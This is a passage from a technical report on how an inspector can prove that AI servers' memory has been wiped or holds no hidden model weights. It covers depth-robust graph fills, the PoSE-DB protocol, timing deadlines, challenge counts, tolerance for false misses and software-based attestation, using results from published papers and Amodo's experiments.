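| 4 | 1 and 2 | 17 + 4 + 99 + 490 = 610 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 17 + 5 + 150 + 56 = 228 | 89 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 17 + 6 + 150 + 56 = 229 | 61 |

An honest prover ends up with 89 and 61 in memory. A cheat keeps 89 and puts its own data in the other slot. If the verifier asks for that slot, the cheat has to compute 33 and 70, then 50 and 8, then 61. With two processors it can compute both labels in a row at once, but it has to finish each row before starting the next, so it needs at least three steps. Storing 50 from the middle row instead doesn't help, because the cheat still needs node 4's label for either answer and has to start from the first row to compute it. Whichever single label the cheat keeps, at least one of the two questions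 takes three steps, so it fails that question if the deadline allows only two.

The general property is *depth-robustness*. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a graph with μ labels to be stored. The graph is (μ, γ)-depth-robust if, after any r < μ nodes are removed, at least μ − r of the stored nodes still lie at the end of a path of γ or more nodes. Removing a node represents saving its label, so the cheat doesn't have to compute it. The toy graph is (2, 3)-depth-robust. In a larger depth-robust graph, a cheat that saves 1,000 labels too few will have at least 1,000 locations that each take at least γ sequential hashes to rebuild.

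The labels that stay in memory are *robust labels*. samdorey calls the rest, like those of nodes 1 to 4, scaffolding.

The device also needs memory to work in. In the toy example, 50 and 8 both depend on 33 and 70, so the prover can't overwrite 33 with 50 until it has computed 8. It puts 50 in a spare slot, replaces 70 with 8, and then moves 50 into 33's slot. The spare slot is *scratch space*, which the fill can't cover while the device is using it. If scratch space grew with the memory, a large device would have a large unchecked area. Bursuc and colleagues therefore look for graphs that a device can label *in place*, with a fixed amount of scratch space however many labels it stores.

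They could find no existing graph that was both robust enough and possible to label in place, so they built one. It joins two copies of a smaller graph through butterfly networks, which repeat the crossing pattern of the toy example on a larger scale. Each of the two copies is itself made in the same way, down to single nodes. Only labels from the second copy stay in memory. To store 2ᵏ robust labels, the device has to compute

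(*k*² + *k* + 3) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2

hashes. That comes to about 46 hashes per stored label for 16 labels, 550 for 65,536 labels, and 2,118 for 4.3 billion.

### What PoSE-DB proves

Most earlier erasure protocols kept Perito and Tsudik's assumption that the device is completely isolated. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) tried to drop it by using *distance bounding*, in which the verifier allows too little time for each reply for a signal to reach a distant helper and return. Bursuc and colleagues, including Trujillo-Rasua, later found that a cheating device could discard parts of the fill during the questioning, once later questions could no longer reach them.

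Their replacement is a family of three protocols called PoSE-DB, short for "proof of secure erasure with distance bounding". The memory consists of *m* blocks of *w* bits each. A session has *r* rounds and a time limit Δ for each reply.

1. In the initialisation phase, the verifier sends either random data or a seed, and the device fills its memory.
2. In the interactive phase, the verifier picks a random block in each round, asks for its contents and times the reply.
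3. In the verification phase, the verifier accepts only if every reply was correct and arrived within Δ.

The security model gives the cheat a great deal of help. Its distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power, sees every message, and can rewrite the device's memory between rounds. The one restriction is that the helper can't act between a challenge and its reply. During that time the device is on its own, with *M* bits of memory and time for at most *q* hashes. If *q* is less than γ, then

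probability that the cheat passes ≤ (*M*′ / *m*)ʳ + 2^(−*w*₀)

where *M*′ is roughly the number of labels that fit in *M* bits, and the last term is negligible for labels of ordinary length. A cheat that leaves a tenth of the memory free has at most about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a round, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of surviving 71 rounds. The bound is close to the best possible, because a prover that just stores nine-tenths of the labels does about that well.

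The share of memory that the protocol guarantees is erased therefore depends on the number of rounds. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) report that 71 rounds guarantee 90 per cent and that 99 per cent would take hundreds of rounds, which they consider too slow for small devices on Bluetooth. A server that answers each round in a millisecond would finish 700 rounds in less than a second.

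The proof counts *M*′ as *M*/*w* only for a cheat that never guesses, which Bursuc and colleagues call graph-restricted. Such a cheat may compress or combine labels however it likes, but it only computes hashes that belong to the graph and only gives answers that are certain to be right. For a cheat without these restrictions, the proof divides *M* by a smaller number, *w*₀ = *w* − log₂*m* − log₂*q*. With 130 GiB of 256-bit labels and 40,900 hashes per round, *w*₀ is about 209, so the proof guarantees at most 82 per cent of the memory, and 24 GiB could remain free.

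This is a weakness in the proof, but it doesn't provide an attack that would free those 24 GiB. Bursuc and colleagues think the restricted cheat is plausible and want future work to close the gap. Until then, a verifier could use 512-bit labels, which would halve the unproven share to about 9 per cent.

The other limitation matters more in a data centre. PoSE-DB replaces isolation with the assumption that the machine's link to any helper is too slow for the helper to answer within Δ. If Δ is one millisecond, a neighbouring server can answer in time, so the verifier has to disconnect the machine or set a much shorter deadline.

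### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, using a laptop a metre away as the verifier. The seven included PoSE-DB, Perito and Tsudik's protocol, and two that generate the fill from a graph, one published by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs in 2011 and the other by Karvelas and Kiayias in 2014. The table leaves out a streamed protocol by Karame and Li, which took almost exactly as long as Perito and Tsudik's.

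| Protocol | Fill | Share erased | Allows a distant helper | 2 KB on a slow chip | 8 KB on a faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | streamed | all | no | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | generated | all | no | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | generated | 1/32 | no | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| PoSE-DB, random data | streamed | 90% | yes | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| PoSE-DB, full graph | generated | 90% | yes | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
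| PoSE-DB, small graphs | generated | 90% | yes | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

Streaming the fill was quicker than generating it on the slow chip, which had a simple Bluetooth module with little overhead. Generating it was quicker on the faster chip, whose newer Bluetooth system added a delay to every message. The choice of hash function mattered as much. On a chip with built-in support for AES encryption, filling 2 KB with the full PoSE-DB graph took 8.6 seconds using an AES-based hash and 219 seconds using Ascon, a hash designed for small devices.

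The shares in the table come from the protocols' designs and proofs. In the experiments, each protocol erased a fixed block of memory because a larger block risked overwriting data the program was using.

The two older graph protocols look good here only because the memory is tiny. The number of hashes in the 2011 protocol grows with the square of the memory, so the 4.4 billion labels that fit in 130 GiB would need about 10¹⁹ hashes, or thousands of years at the speed samdorey measured. The 2014 protocol scales much better but guarantees only 1/32 of the memory, about 4 GiB out of 130.

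### Proofs of space

A *proof of space* is a similar technique with a different purpose. It lets a prover show that it has set aside a large amount of storage, for example to take part in a cryptocurrency that rewards storage instead of computation. The prover fills the storage during a long setup phase, then answers questions about the contents in a short second phase.

Bursuc and colleagues explain why a verifier can't just use these protocols to wipe a device. An honest prover may need memory proportional to *m* log *m* to prove that it has stored *m* blocks. A storage company can buy more disks, but in an erasure check a cheat could hide data in the extra memory. With billions of blocks, log *m* is about 32, so the guarantee would cover only a few per cent of the device. Proofs of space also assume that the machine has no outside help while it answers the verifier's questions.

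The two kinds of protocol share a theoretical weakness. The security proofs for graph labelling treat H as a *random oracle*, an imaginary function whose outputs are completely random and unpredictable until computed. Real hash functions only resemble one. In *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, Ball and Guan (2026) show how to build a proof of space, in this sense of the term, that needs neither a random oracle nor an assumption made up for the purpose, and they say they know of no earlier one.

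The construction starts from a function that turns a short seed into a long string *y*. A device with plenty of time can compute *y* from the seed, but one with little time can't produce *y* from any description much shorter than *y*, even if it also has the seed. Such functions exist if some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits are allowed to guess, which is a conjecture in complexity theory.

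During setup, the prover computes and stores *y*, hashes it into a single commitment, and prepares a short proof that the commitment matches the right *y*. The verifier later asks for bits at random positions. The prover has to return them quickly, along with the short proof and the hashes that link the bits to the commitment. The verifier doesn't have to recompute any part of *y*, whereas with a labelled graph it has to compute the expected answers.

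The strength of this guarantee depends on what else one assumes. With a SNARG, a powerful kind of short proof, a cheat must store almost as much as an honest prover. With only an ordinary secure hash function, the protocol guarantees only that a cheat stores at least *N*^(1/*c*) bits when an honest prover stores *N*, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 2 and an honest prover stored 130 GiB, the guaranteed minimum would be about 130 KB. Ball and Guan study whether such protocols are possible and do not offer this one for practical use. For now, anyone who wants to wipe a real server with a seed has to trust that the hash function behaves enough like a random oracle.

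### Amodo's wipe experiments

The engineers at Amodo Design chose the PoSE-DB graph for AI servers and tried it first on a Raspberry Pi 5. The operating system gives ordinary programs virtual addresses rather than direct access to physical memory, and can move their data to disk or shut them down if it needs the space. The team therefore built the erasure program into the operating system's kernel. They also booted the machine over the network so that no copy of the operating system sat on a memory card. The prover's program, written in C, and the verifier's, written in Rust, shared the code for the graph and the hashes.

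samdorey reports that the program filled all of the attached solid-state disk as well as most of the RAM, though slowly. To save scratch space, it wrote each node's number and list of parents into the location reserved for the label, and then overwrote them with the label. The team also sped it up by using several processor cores and instructions that perform many identical operations at once.

The next tests used a server with a 32-core AMD processor and an H200. The inputs to each hash are only 56 to 192 bytes long, and most hash functions are designed for longer ones. On the processor, SipHash and DUAL-AES-PRF outperformed both SHA and BLAKE3, the function Amodo uses on the GPU. Amodo chose DUAL-AES-PRF for the processor, which has built-in AES circuits that the function uses.

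samdorey argues that DUAL-AES-PRF is good enough because it behaves like a random oracle, even though it is not a cryptographic hash. This needs more support. A PRF, or pseudo-random function, is only supposed to look random to someone who doesn't have the key, and here the prover needs the key to generate the fill. Anyone with the key can also run AES backwards. That doesn't mean a shortcut through the graph exists, but cryptographers should look for one before a verifier relies on this function against a government.

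Filling the memory with a single large graph is far too slow. It takes about 4.4 billion robust 32-byte labels to fill 130 GiB, and the device has to compute about 2,084 labels for each one it keeps, or 9.1 trillion in total. At 40.9 million hashes per second, that takes roughly 61 hours.

samdorey has corrected these figures since first publishing them. The original calculation left out part of the requirement that only robust labels may stay in memory. This requirement accounts for most of the work, and without it a prover could discard the labels that are easy to rebuild.

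The large graph is slow because it is much stronger than it needs to be. Its γ is about 4.3 billion, so rebuilding a missing label would take at least 105 seconds at the measured speed, when the deadline is one millisecond. The proof only requires γ to exceed *q*, which is 40,900 here. Since γ must be a power of two in this construction, 65,536 would be enough.

Amodo therefore splits the memory into chunks, each with its own graph of 65,536 robust labels. Each chunk is 2 MiB, so 130 GiB holds 66,560 of them. Bursuc and colleagues prove that separate depth-robust graphs remain depth-robust when taken together, so a cheat gains nothing by dropping whole chunks. Their small-graph protocol for microcontrollers uses the same idea, with only 16 labels in each graph.

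Under the formula above, chunking reduces the work for each stored label to about 550 hashes, roughly a quarter as many as before. It also lets the processor work on 32 chunks at once. If 40.9 million hashes per second is the speed of a single thread, the two savings together cut the 61 hours to about half an hour.

A shorter deadline would further reduce the computation needed to fill the memory. With a ten-microsecond deadline, *q* would be 409 and γ could be 512, which takes 186 hashes per label.

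The parallel hashing that helps an honest prover complicates the security argument. The theorem limits the total number of hashes a cheat can compute in a round, and 32 threads at the measured speed could compute 1.3 million in a millisecond, far above 65,536. The cheat still can't rebuild a label in time, because the hashes along the path must be computed one after another. The proof uses that ordering, so it can probably be adapted to a parallel cheat, but someone should write out the adapted bound before a treaty depends on it.

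To know the right answer for one location, the verifier also has to generate that location's chunk, which takes 36 million hashes, or just under a second on one thread. It can do this before the check or while the prover is filling its memory, and it can skip any chunk it doesn't plan to ask about.

From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, excluding its disks, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes, assuming γ = 65,536 for the host DRAM and 32,768 for the HBM. This extrapolates to different hardware and depends heavily on the tray's processors. If a tray has about 0.94 TB of host DRAM, an eighteenth of the rack's 17 TB, filling it in that time requires about 6.3 billion hashes per second, roughly 150 times the 40.9 million per second measured on the AMD processor. A tray has two 72-core processors, so the estimate is plausible if each core hashes at about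 that measured rate.

Including disks makes the wipe much longer. Filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours at the average speed of Amodo's test drive. Writing to several drives at once would shorten this, and samdorey plans to test that, along with wiping only part of each system at a time.

Even 24 hours may be an underestimate if the processor has to generate the fill for the disks. It would need to compute 2.9 billion hashes per second to keep up with a drive that writes 160 MiB per second. The test machine's 32 threads can compute at most 1.3 billion, so 15 TB would take them about 55 hours. samdorey suggests using the GPU if hashing becomes the bottleneck. Streaming random data to the machine might be simpler, because a 400-gigabit link can deliver 15 TB in five minutes, and the only remaining delay would be writing the data to the disks.

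## Choosing the challenges, the deadline and the pass mark

Once the memory is filled, the verifier asks for the values at random locations and times the replies. It has to decide how many locations to check, how long to wait for each reply, and how many late or wrong replies to allow before it fails the machine.

### How many locations to ask about

Suppose a cheat has replaced a fraction *f* of the fill with its own data. A challenge to one random location lands on intact fill with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier chooses each location independently, *r* challenges all land on intact fill with probability

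(1 − *f*)ʳ

The same rule is common in cloud storage, where customers check that a provider still has their files. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016), for example, uses it to calculate how often a server with damaged files would pass an audit.

For a 99 per cent chance of catching the cheat, (1 − *f*)ʳ must be no more than 0.01, so *r* must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *f*). For a 1 per cent gap this comes to 458.2, which rounds up to 459 challenges.

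| Missing share of the fill | Missing data on an H200 | Challenges for a 99% chance of catching it | Longest duration, at one millisecond each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 GB | 44 | 0.04 seconds |
| 1% | 1.4 GB | 459 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.1% | 141 MB | 4,603 | 5 seconds |
| 0.01% | 14 MB | 46,050 | 46 seconds |

The size of the memory doesn't appear in the formula. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues likewise point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that checking 460 random blocks of a file is enough to catch 1 per cent corruption more than 99 per cent of the time, however long the file is. But 1 per cent of a larger memory is more data, so the verifier should work out *f* from the smallest amount of hidden data it wants to catch.

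Spot checks will miss very small gaps. Ateniese and colleagues accept that spot checks can't detect damage to a single byte, and they add error-correcting codes so that the owner can repair small losses. A verifier looking for hidden AI models can ignore a gap of a few megabytes, but it should not rely on a spot check to show that a 32-byte cryptographic key is no longer in memory.

Spreading the hidden data over many devices doesn't help the cheat much if every device gets 459 challenges. A cheat who hides 1.4 GB on one H200 escapes detection 1 per cent of the time. If the cheat spreads the same 1.4 GB over 100 H200s, it takes up only 0.01 per cent of each device's memory, but the verifier now issues 45,900 challenges in total, and the cheat still escapes about 1 per cent of the time.

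### Sampling devices

The same arithmetic applies when the verifier has time to check only some of the devices. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) tests it on 1,000 stored files. With one bit changed in each of ten files, random samples of 300 caught at least one altered file 97 per cent of the time. This matches the theory, because each altered file has a 70 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If only one file is altered, a sample of 300 finds it 30 per cent of the time.

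A verifier can make up for a small sample by drawing a new one every day, but this may take a long time. If it checks 1 per cent of the devices each day, it needs 459 days for a 99 per cent chance of picking one particular cheating device. At 30 per cent a day it needs 13 days.

The verifier should choose which devices to challenge only after every device has filled its memory. If the prover knows the choice beforehand, it can move its hidden data to the devices that won't be challenged.

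### Keeping the questions unpredictable

A prover that knew all 459 locations in advance could store only their 32-byte values, less than 15 KB in total, and use the rest of the memory for other work. The verifier must therefore draw the locations from its own source of randomness and reveal them one at a time. If it sent them together with a single deadline, the prover could request every missing value from another machine at once and be delayed by only one round trip.

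Bursuc and colleagues prove that independent questions also prevent a distant helper from gaining any advantage by rearranging the memory between rounds. The helper learns nothing about the next question from earlier ones, so it can do no better than to choose the best contents at the start and leave them unchanged.

If the checks run during normal operation, the prover must not be able to guess when they will come, or it could load the right data a minute before each one. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, wait a random time of up to two minutes between challenges, with every length of wait equally likely. Under this schedule the safest time to cheat is just after a challenge, when the chance of another within ten seconds is 8 per cent. A schedule with the same average wait but a constant chance of a challenge at every moment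 would raise that to 15 per cent. Monfared and colleagues see no practical advantage in such alternatives, and they are probably right, because a cheating prover that faces more than a thousand challenges a day won't go undetected for long at either rate.

### Setting the deadline

The deadline has to be long enough for an honest machine and too short for any way of cheating:

honest response time + noise < deadline < honest response time + shortest delay from cheating

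The method comes from distance bounding, which engineers developed for contactless cards and similar devices. A thief can use two radios to relay messages between a shop's payment terminal and a card in someone's pocket across town, and every answer will be correct because the real card gives it. But the relay adds a delay, which the terminal can detect by timing the replies. Early protocols timed the exchange of single bits. Bursuc and colleagues point out that newer ones use longer messages, such as the 32-bit packets in the payment-card standard, which makes it realistic to ask for a whole block of memory. They add that the evidence that longer messages are feasible rests on the assumption that attackers use off-the-shelf equipment, and a government would not be limited to that.

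The speed of light limits how far away a relay's helper can be. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so allowing for the round trip, a one-millisecond deadline rules out helpers more than 100 km away, and a one-microsecond deadline rules out those more than 100 metres away. To exclude a server two metres away by the speed of light alone, the verifier would have to notice a delay of 20 nanoseconds.

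In practice the equipment at each end adds much more delay than the light's travel time between them. Keysight's *which latency are you actually measuring* (2026) gives a round trip of 5–10 microseconds for writing 128 KB to another server's memory over a 400-gigabit link. Transmission takes about 2.6 microseconds of this, and Keysight attributes most of the rest to the network card, which has to process the request, move the data and confirm delivery. A 32-byte answer needs almost no transmission time, so the card accounts for an even larger share of its delay. This delay helps the verifier, but a prover could remove some of it by secretly replacing its network cards with faster, purpose-built ones, so inspectors need to check the cards as well as the cables.

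An honest machine reads its own DRAM in about 0.1 microseconds. The table shows how much longer a cheat would take. The times for disks and remote memory are Cankaya's response times. The time to rebuild a value is based on 65,536 hashes at the speed samdorey measured, and the time to reach a helper 200 km away is how long light takes to get there and back.

| How the cheat gets a missing value | Delay it adds | Too slow if the verifier allows an extra 1,000 µs? | An extra 10 µs? | An extra 0.5 µs? |
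|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a helper 200 km away | 2,000 µs | yes | yes | yes |
| Rebuilds it by hashing | 1,600 µs | yes | yes | yes |
| Reads it from a very fast disk | 3–6 µs | no | no | yes |
| Reads it from another server by RDMA | 1–2 µs | no | no | yes |

samdorey's one-millisecond deadline is deliberately generous. That is safe for designing the fill, because a cheat that can't rebuild a label in a millisecond can't do so in less. samdorey also expects the timeout to stop the prover from fetching data from another device, but as the table shows, it can't exclude one in the same building.

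### Telling one server from its neighbour

A verifier that keeps the one-millisecond deadline has to cut cables, but it can leave groups of servers connected. It can treat each group as one response-time domain, fill the memory of all its servers together, and cut only the cables that leave the group. Once all the memory in the group is full, it doesn't matter which server answers, unless the verifier needs evidence about one particular chip.

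The alternative is to set a much shorter deadline and place a *probe*, a timing device that the verifier controls, very close to the memory. The size of a response-time domain depends on where the probe sits. A microsecond's difference may be clear at the server's own network socket, but it is lost in the noise behind several busy switches, and the domain may then grow to include a whole row of servers.

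Cankaya expects noise of tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds at the network socket, if the server's software bypasses the operating system and constantly watches for requests. He cites measurements on the PCIe connection inside a server in which 99.9 per cent of readings fell within 80 nanoseconds. That is encouraging, but at that rate 37 per cent of honest machines would give at least one reply outside that range in a check of 459 challenges. A reply that was 200 nanoseconds late wouldn't matter, but the verifier couldn't tell one that was two microseconds late from a remote read. The verifier therefore needs to know how late the slowest honest replies are, which a typical noise figure doesn't show.

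Since Cankaya's paper, nobody appears to have published the missing demonstration that a network probe can distinguish the DRAM of two servers. Cankaya also lists basic measurements that someone still has to make, such as how quickly different kinds of memory respond when measured at the server's socket, behind a few switches and at a PCIe port inside the machine. The 0.1-microsecond figure is for the processor's memory. A request for data in HBM also has to reach the GPU, which takes longer and may add noise.

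Averaging the reply times would help against a prover that kept the entire fill on another server. If each reply has 100 nanoseconds of noise, the average of 459 replies is accurate to about 5 nanoseconds, and remote storage would raise it by at least 1,000. Averaging helps much less when only 1 per cent of the fill is elsewhere, because the average then rises by only 10 to 20 nanoseconds, and a small error in the verifier's figure for an honest machine could hide that.

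Cost will also affect the choice. Cankaya thinks one probe for each group of GPUs connected by NVLink would cost far less than the GPUs, but one for every server would be expensive. The network taps in his wider design already record precise times, so with some modification they might also send the challenges. Cutting cables needs no new timing technology, but it stops the machines from working together, so it suits an occasional wipe better than frequent checks.

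### Memory-printing on phones

A timing boundary is easier to use when the two kinds of storage differ greatly in speed. Jakobsson and Johansson's 2010 paper, *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, uses the difference in speed between a phone's RAM and its flash storage to find malicious software. Their method, memory-printing, first moves the contents of RAM to flash, then fills the RAM with pseudo-random data and updates that data in a scattered order. A program that stays in RAM has to keep some of the pseudo-random data in the slower flash.

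On an Android G1 phone with 128 MB of RAM, reading or writing four bytes took about 20 nanoseconds in RAM and at least one microsecond, or 50 times as long, in flash. Flash is quicker when it can read a whole page at once, so the challenge accesses memory in a scattered order, with every step jumping to a different page. Each step also depends on the result of the one before, so the phone can't skip ahead.

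Jakobsson and Johansson argue that even one missing byte would slow the phone down noticeably, whereas random sampling would almost never find it. To redirect a single location, the malware has to intercept memory accesses, which adds at least one comparison to each iteration of the loop. An iteration takes about 32 processor cycles, or 80 nanoseconds, and a full pass covers 33.5 million locations, so even one extra cycle per iteration would add about 84 milliseconds to the pass.

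This argument holds only if nobody can write a faster version of the program. Jakobsson and Johansson consider that a reasonable assumption because the program is so simple. It would be riskier on a modern GPU, where a government's engineers might find an optimisation that the verifier had missed and use the time saved to hide the extra work. Jakobsson and Johansson tested a close variant of the method only on a small development board.

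They also had trouble with network noise. A message took about 80 milliseconds to cross a 3G network, and variation in that delay could easily hide a few slow reads from flash. They proposed using the phone's SIM card as the timer. The card would count steadily while waiting for each result, then send the counts to the verifier in a form the phone's software couldn't forge. Cankaya's proposal to place a probe at the server's socket solves the same problem in much the same way.

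The verifier changes the seed often to stop malware from sending the whole task to a faster computer. The malware has to forward every new seed and wait for the result, which added at least 14 milliseconds each time over local Wi-Fi. In a data centre the equivalent delay is 1–2 microseconds, about ten thousand times shorter.

### Asking about all the memory at once

Monfared and colleagues avoid the need for microsecond timing by testing a large block of memory at once. They put 60 GB of random data on an H100, and each challenge makes the GPU calculate a hash that depends on this data and a fresh random number. They ran 550 tests, some with the data in HBM and some with it in the host's memory. Response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is large enough to detect over an ordinary network connection.

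They also ran language models on the same GPU during the test. A 72-billion-parameter model didn't fit beside the 60 GB of challenge data, so some of that data spilled into host memory and the response slowed down. A verifier would want to catch this kind of violation. But they didn't set a formal threshold or measure how often the test would pass a cheat or fail an honest operator.

The size of the gap makes it unclear how much memory the test covers. By the paper's approximation, moving the data out of HBM should add a delay equal to the data's size divided by the speed of the link. Moving 60 GB over PCIe 5, at 64 GB per second, would add about 0.9 seconds. If the actual gap is close to 350 milliseconds, each challenge may be reading only about 22 GB.

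A large challenge makes it slow to bring in the missing data, but the prover can instead forward the challenge to another server with the same GPU and the same 60 GB. That server could calculate the hash and return it, adding only a few microseconds to a calculation that takes far longer. Monfared and colleagues accept this because their threat model allows a prover to use another GPU of the same type. Forwarding would defeat a check on one named GPU unless the verifier had cut the cables to other servers.

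### How many misses to forgive

An honest machine will sometimes answer late. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report in *Hostping* that as network cards reach hundreds of gigabits per second, the connections inside the server can become a bottleneck and slow its responses. The verifier has to find out how often this happens before it can interpret a late answer.

If one honest answer in a million is late, a verifier that sends 459 challenges a day to each of 100,000 devices will see about 46 false misses a day. Forgiving one miss per device almost eliminates these false alarms, but it also makes cheating harder to catch. The table shows how this changes both kinds of error, and how many extra challenges it takes to restore a 99 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent gap.

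| Misses forgiven per device | Challenges per device | Chance that a device with a 1% gap passes | Honest devices failed, out of 100,000 checked daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 1% | 46 a day |
| 1 | 459 | 5.6% | one every 95 days |
| 2 | 459 | 16% | one in about 1,700 years |
| 1 | 662 | 1% | one every 46 days |
| 2 | 838 | 1% | one in about 280 years |

These figures assume that late answers are independent, which is unlikely. A congested connection that delays one reply will probably delay the next, so an honest machine with one miss may well have several. False alarms will therefore probably occur more often than once every 1,700 years. The verifier can reduce the problem by spreading the challenges over a longer period, so that a brief disturbance affects only a few.

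The right number of failed challenges to forgive also depends on how much harm each kind of wrong verdict does. Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay (2010), in *Expected loss analysis of thresholded authentication protocols in noisy conditions*, studied this problem for the radio tags used in access cards. They assign one loss to accepting an attacker, another to rejecting an honest user and a small one to each round of questions, then look for the threshold that keeps the expected total loss low whether an attacker or an honest user is answering.

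Their formula for the threshold isn't much use for memory checks. It relies on a general bound that works well for an attacker who has to guess and gets about half the answers wrong, but a prover with a 1 per cent gap gets only 1 per cent wrong. By that bound, the verifier would need about 92,000 challenges to bring both error rates down to 1 per cent, while an exact calculation gives 662.

Their approach of weighing the harm from each kind of error is more useful. Suppose one of the 100,000 devices has a 1 per cent gap and the rest are honest. Forgiving one miss avoids about 46 false failures a day and makes the verifier 4.6 percentage points more likely to pass the cheating device. That is worthwhile unless passing the cheating device is at least 1,000 times as bad as failing an honest one. Forgiving one miss seems sensible if a failure means publicly accusing a government, but the verifier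 can fail a device for a single miss if that only means testing it again.

The verifier can also decide whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the device. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) treats a storage check as a statistical test that starts by assuming the server is *not* storing the data properly. The customer drops that assumption only if a bad server would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing at least as well. By this standard, a device that gets all 459 answers right is cleared of having a 1 per cent gap, but a device with one miss remains under suspicion, because a machine with such a gap would do at least that well 5.6 per cent of the time. One miss doesn't show that the device is cheating either, so the next step is to ask it more questions.

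### Retests

The verifier can give every device that misses a challenge another 459 random challenges, and fail it only if it misses one of those as well. If errors are independent, the verifier retests about 46 honest devices a day and fails one about every 47 days. A device with a 1 per cent gap passes 2 per cent of the time. The retests add about 21,000 challenges a day across the fleet, whereas giving every device 662 challenges instead of 459 would add 20 million.

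A cheat might use the time before the retest to repair its fill. Copying 1.4 GB from another server over a 400-gigabit link takes about 30 milliseconds. The verifier should begin the retest immediately and hide the fact that the device missed a challenge, for example by also giving a second round to some devices that passed. A late repair may not matter after a memory wipe, since the wipe still succeeds if the cheat had to overwrite its hidden data to pass and had nowhere else to copy it.

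A cheat who spreads data across the whole fleet can still get past rules for individual devices. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, which is only 1.4 MB per device when split evenly across 100,000 H200s. Hiding it this way would raise the fleet's misses from 46 a day to about 500. But only about one device a day would have more than one miss, and nearly all the others would pass a retest. The verifier therefore needs a limit on misses for the whole fleet as well as for each device.

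A more patient cheat could try to stay within the normal error rate. Hiding 14 GB across the same fleet would double the misses to about 92 a day. Chance would usually move the total by only about seven, so the verifier would notice the increase if it knew the honest rate well. But if one honest answer in a thousand were late, the cheat could hide 14 TB, enough for 100 models of 140 GB each, without more than doubling the misses. Reducing the number of late honest answers can therefore improve detection more than sending more challenges.

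The prover also has some control over the noise, since it runs the network. It could let its equipment deteriorate until the extra misses looked normal. An agreement could prevent this by setting a maximum miss rate and making the prover responsible for exceeding it, whatever the cause.

### Fault or fraud

A failed check alone doesn't show whether the prover cheated. Cankaya mentions that cosmic rays can flip bits and software can misjudge unusual cases. The checks deter less if the prover can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. He compares this danger to the overconfident intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

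A stray particle that flips one bit of a 256-bit label leaves the other 255 correct, whereas a prover that guesses the label will get only about half the bits right. The verifier can take this difference into account, and the analysis by Dimitrakakis and colleagues allows for partial errors as well as complete ones. But the verifier can't ignore single-bit errors altogether, because a cheating prover could then save a little space by leaving one bit out of every label.

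Late answers are harder to diagnose. Congestion tends to affect many machines behind the same switch at once, and it should clear when other traffic stops. Fetching data from another server adds a similar delay each time, even on a quiet network. The verifier could first repeat the test with other traffic paused, then replace the network card or connect its own probe directly to the server. If answers were still late with all other cables disconnected, inspectors could open the machine and compare it with a reference unit.

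Each of these steps takes up more of the prover's working time and may expose more of its secrets, so the prover will want to know in advance what can trigger them. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on a procedure. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and making each stage of an investigation more intrusive than the last. He also asks whether verifying chemical, biological and nuclear agreements offers lessons for this procedure.

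Computer memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a prover could destroy evidence by crashing a suspicious server before the inspectors arrived. It could then blame the crash on the same fault that had supposedly caused the late answers. The two sides would need to decide beforehand whether a reboot during an investigation counts as a failed check.

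## Testing that the claimed chip gave the answer

Fast, correct answers show that the fill is in memory close to the timer. They show little about the chip attached to that memory, because almost any processor can look up 32 bytes. To test the chip, the verifier can set a task that needs so much computing power or memory bandwidth that only the claimed kind of chip, using its own memory, could finish in time.

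### SWATT and its critics

The idea comes from *software-based attestation*, which tries to show what program a device is running without trusted hardware inside it. Seshadri and colleagues proposed an early version, SWATT, in 2004 for small embedded devices. The verifier sends a random number, which the device uses to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and combine the contents into a checksum. The verifier times the device and computes the same checksum from its own copy of what the memory should contain.

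Malware that has replaced part of the program can keep the original bytes elsewhere and supply them when the checksum reads that part. But it can't predict which reads will be from the replaced part, so it has to check the address of every read. As with memory-printing on phones, the extra instructions add up to a delay that the verifier can measure.

This works only if nobody can write a faster checksum program or find room for the malware. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and a related family of schemes, using ordinary commercial sensors. They also described two more general attacks. One compresses the device's legitimate program to make space for malicious code. An incompressible fill would prevent this. The other uses a return-oriented rootkit, which is malware that strings together fragments of the device's legitimate code and so needs very little code of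 its own.

Bursuc and colleagues blame SWATT's weakness mainly on a checksum function and time limits that were "rather ad hoc". Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) similarly complained that earlier researchers had "only vaguely discussed" the whole field's goals and assumptions. They developed a formal model and a protocol with a security proof. Bursuc and colleagues point out that even this protocol fails if the device can get the answer from another machine. They also object to long tests, because a cheating device can use the time to rebuild whatever it is missing.

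### SAGE on an A100

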